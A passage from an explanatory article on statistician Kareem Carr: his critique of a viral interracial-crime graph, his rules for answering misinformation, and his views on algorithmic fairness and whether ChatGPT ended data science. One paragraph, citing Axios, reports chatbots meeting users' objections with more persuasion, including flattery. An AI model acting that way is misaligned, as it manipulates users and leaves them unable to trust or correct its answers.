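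Carr's most ambitious objection was about how researchers construct the things they measure. "Crime" doesn't exist in nature, he wrote, because people decide what counts as a crime. He compared measuring crime in two groups to an experiment with two particle detectors. If one detector is switched on for longer, or misses more particles, nobody can tell from the two counts which particle is more common. He asked whether police and courts are equally likely to investigate, arrest and convict people of different races. He said he faced the same measurement problem in his own research, where instruments for measuring gene activity vary widely.

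It is a good lesson, but he applied it to the wrong detector. The Bureau of Justice Statistics explains that the survey covers crimes that victims never reported to the police. The offender's race is whatever the victim perceived, so bias in arrests and convictions doesn't affect the graph. But in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*, the statistician Lohr (2025) points out that only about 40% of people aged 18 to 24 responded in 2024, although they usually have the highest rates of victimization. The survey also misses crimes that people choose not to mention, such as violence by a partner.

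Carr also had a minor complaint that the graph gave one figure as 112,365 when the percentages behind it justified only 112,000. Sampling error is a much bigger problem. Excluding simple assaults lowers the white share of offenders against black victims to 5.4%, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Criminal Victimization, 2018* (2020), a set of supplementary tables. The standard error is 2.6 percentage points, so the true share could be close to zero or nearly twice as high. The gap also varies over time. The rates for 2012–15 imply that black-on-white violence was about six times as common as the reverse, not nine.

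### What his critics said

In June 2023, City Journal, a magazine published by a free-market think tank, accused Carr of asking why things happen before establishing what happens. It also called his defense of the media circular, saying he assumed that racism causes white-on-black violence and used this to justify the extra coverage. The first complaint is fair, because people can reasonably point out that one count is much larger than the other before anyone has explained why. The second has some force, because Carr offered his account of journalists' motives as a suspicion and gave no evidence for it. But the graph contains no data on press coverage, so it couldn't support Musk's claim about the media either.

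The economics writer Noah Smith was more sympathetic. In Noahpinion's *Interracial violence is rare in the United States*, he wrote that the number of attacks isn't the same as the risk of being attacked. In 2012–15, black offenders committed 3.1 violent crimes a year per 1,000 white people, and white offenders committed 2.8 per 1,000 black people. The risks were almost equal, although the counts were very different. By 2018 the rates had moved further apart, to about 3.2 and 1.8. These rates are more useful than either bar in the graph for judging how afraid to be.

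Carr showed that the graph can't support a conclusion about racial motives. But he didn't explain the ninefold gap, and a reader who repeated his point about group size would lose an argument with a critic like Carl.

### His rules for answering false claims

Carr gave Harvard three rules for correcting misinformation. The first is to answer only claims that already have a large audience, because a rebuttal can spread the original post. The second is to be selective about which errors to correct. During the pandemic, he concentrated on promoting masks and vaccines instead of responding to every inaccurate tweet. The third is for academics to make their point as simple as they can, "then try to make it even simpler".

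The crime thread shows a risk in the advice about simplicity. "The vast majority" and "58 year olds to 27 year olds" are simple and memorable, but both are wrong, and an opponent can check them. Carr's own item for Harvard includes the necessary condition that the simple version must still be true.

Carr answers false claims because people come to believe what they hear repeatedly, which he calls "the illusion of truth". It is less certain whether his answers help. Smith feared that Carr was "swimming against the tide", because same-race violence doesn't frighten people the way interracial violence does. Redrawing a bad chart may not help much either. *Misleading Beyond Visual Tricks* (Lisnic, Polychronis and colleagues, 2023) examined COVID-19 charts on social media and found that people also use accurately drawn charts to support misinformation, through errors of reasoning. The crime graph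 is an example, so Carr's points about causes are more valuable than his points about format.

Musk posted figures on interracial violence again in 2026, according to Atlanta Black Star's *Elon Musk Pushes Interracial Violence Numbers to Justify a Racist Narrative* (2026). But Carr was writing for the people who see such posts, and nobody appears to have measured how many he persuaded.

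## What has Carr said about AI, and how did he come to it?

By December 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Carr was publicly discussing whether algorithms are neutral. In August 2025 he wrote about how ChatGPT had affected data science, his own field. These two items show how he approached AI, but they don't establish his position in the debates about AI hype or existential risk.

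### Neutral algorithms

The first item is the podcast episode *Statistically True with Kareem Carr*, which Carr mentioned to his school. He and Hayes talked about pandemic statistics, the 2 + 2 = 5 thread, skepticism about numbers and "the importance of neutral AI algorithms". That phrase comes from the show's description of the episode, which doesn't give Carr's reasons.

In 2021 the public debate about biased algorithms was largely about programs that score people, for example to decide who gets a loan, a job interview or extra medical care. Such a program can be accurate and still produce unfair results. Suppose a hospital offers extra help to patients whose predicted medical costs are above $8,000 a year. Patients in one neighborhood cost $10,000, while equally sick patients in another cost $7,000 because they live far from a clinic and go less often. A program could predict both figures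 correctly, with no information about race or income, and the second group would get no help. The hospital wanted to know who was sick, but it trained the program to predict spending. Carr had warned of this general problem in 2020, when he wrote that a score may not behave like the thing it is supposed to measure.

It is also hard to say what "neutral" means. Imagine a lender that sorts applicants into high and low risk, and two groups of 100 applicants who differ in how many would fail to repay:

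| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high risk | 80 | 20 |
| Defaulters among those rated high risk | 48 (60%) | 12 (60%) |
| Defaulters among those rated low risk | 2 of 20 (10%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Reliable borrowers rated high risk | 32 of 50 (64%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

The lender can call this neutral, because a high-risk rating means a 60% chance of default in either group. But a reliable borrower in group A is more than six times as likely to get a high-risk rating as one in group B. Better programming won't remove this conflict unless it makes the predictions perfect, because when two groups default at different rates, an imperfect rating can't both mean the same thing in each group and produce each kind of error at the same rate. Someone has to decide which kind of neutrality matters more, and Carr's old question about definitions is a good place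 to start.

Large language models make the problem harder. The hospital chose what its program predicts, so it could retrain the program to predict illness. A language model learns by predicting what comes next in its training text, and it picks up people's prejudices the same way it picks up grammar and facts. Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, argues that harmful biases are an inevitable result of how developers currently design these systems, and that nobody can deal with the problem properly without rethinking the assumptions behind that design. If he is right, developers cannot make a finished language model neutral. But the size of a bias can still vary, so it is worth measuring and reducing even on Resnik's view.

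### Did ChatGPT kill data science?

Carr started his newsletter on November 18, 2022, twelve days before ChatGPT came out. He restarted it in August 2025, and his third post after that, "Did ChatGPT Kill Data Science?", appeared on August 14, a week after OpenAI released GPT-5. It was the only one of his ten posts from that August to October to mention AI in its title or opening line.

The post begins, "Before large language models like ChatGPT, we had traditional machine learning." Carr knew the older method from his 2020 paper on longevity genes, which depended on examples with known answers. For many jobs involving text, a language model doesn't need such examples. A company that wanted to find the safety complaints among 1,000 customer comments once had to label many comments by hand and train a program on them. Now an employee can paste the comments into a language model and describe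 in a sentence what counts as a safety complaint.

The employee still has to find out whether the answer is right. Say the model flags 120 of the 1,000 comments. Someone reads a random sample and finds that the model catches 90% of real safety complaints but also flags 5% of the other comments. If p is the true share of safety complaints, then

0.90p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.12

which gives p ≈ 8.2%. There are about 82 safety complaints, not 120, and more than a third of the flags are false alarms. The model has replaced the training of a classifier, but someone had to draw the sample, judge the comments and do the correction.

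People often skip that step. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reported in May that techniques such as having a chatbot consult relevant documents had made answers more accurate but had not eliminated errors. It also reported that the products still encourage people to assume a polished answer is correct. Challenging the chatbot isn't a reliable test either. Axios described cases where people objected to answers they thought were wrong and the AI responded with more persuasion, including flattery.

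The tools have changed a great deal since Carr asked his question. In an early 2026 post reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". These AI systems write and run programs with little supervision, and Karpathy wrote that they could now get through large, long tasks. That change came four months after Carr's post, so any judgment about AI and programming from the summer of 2025 needs revising.

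Some data scientists felt the effect directly. In SuperDataScience's *How AI Erased My Career Moat*, Jon Krohn said he had spent 20 years building a career in machine learning, which included research at Oxford, a bestselling book on deep learning and leading data science teams, and that within a few months AI had wiped out the advantage his technical skills gave him. This is one man's account of his own career, and losing an advantage over other people is different from having no work to do. But one would expect an expert like him to be among the last affected.

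*Thoughts on AI in academia* describes a test in statistical genetics, which is closer to Carr's own research. Nine projects from an existing list of those suitable for a PhD rotation, the short trial period a doctoral student spends in a laboratory, were rewritten as instructions for two AI systems, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The instructions were fairly general, much like what one might tell a colleague who already knew the field. *Thoughts on AI in academia* concludes that language models "can now mimic PhD-level capabilities".

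If data science means writing the code for an analysis that someone else has specified, AI can now do much of it. But the geneticist had picked projects worth doing, and his instructions defined exactly which quantity the AI should estimate. In Carr's argument about the crime graph, the arithmetic behind the two bars was correct. The dispute was about whether those were the right numbers to compare, and an AI system that drew the same bars on request would not have settled it.
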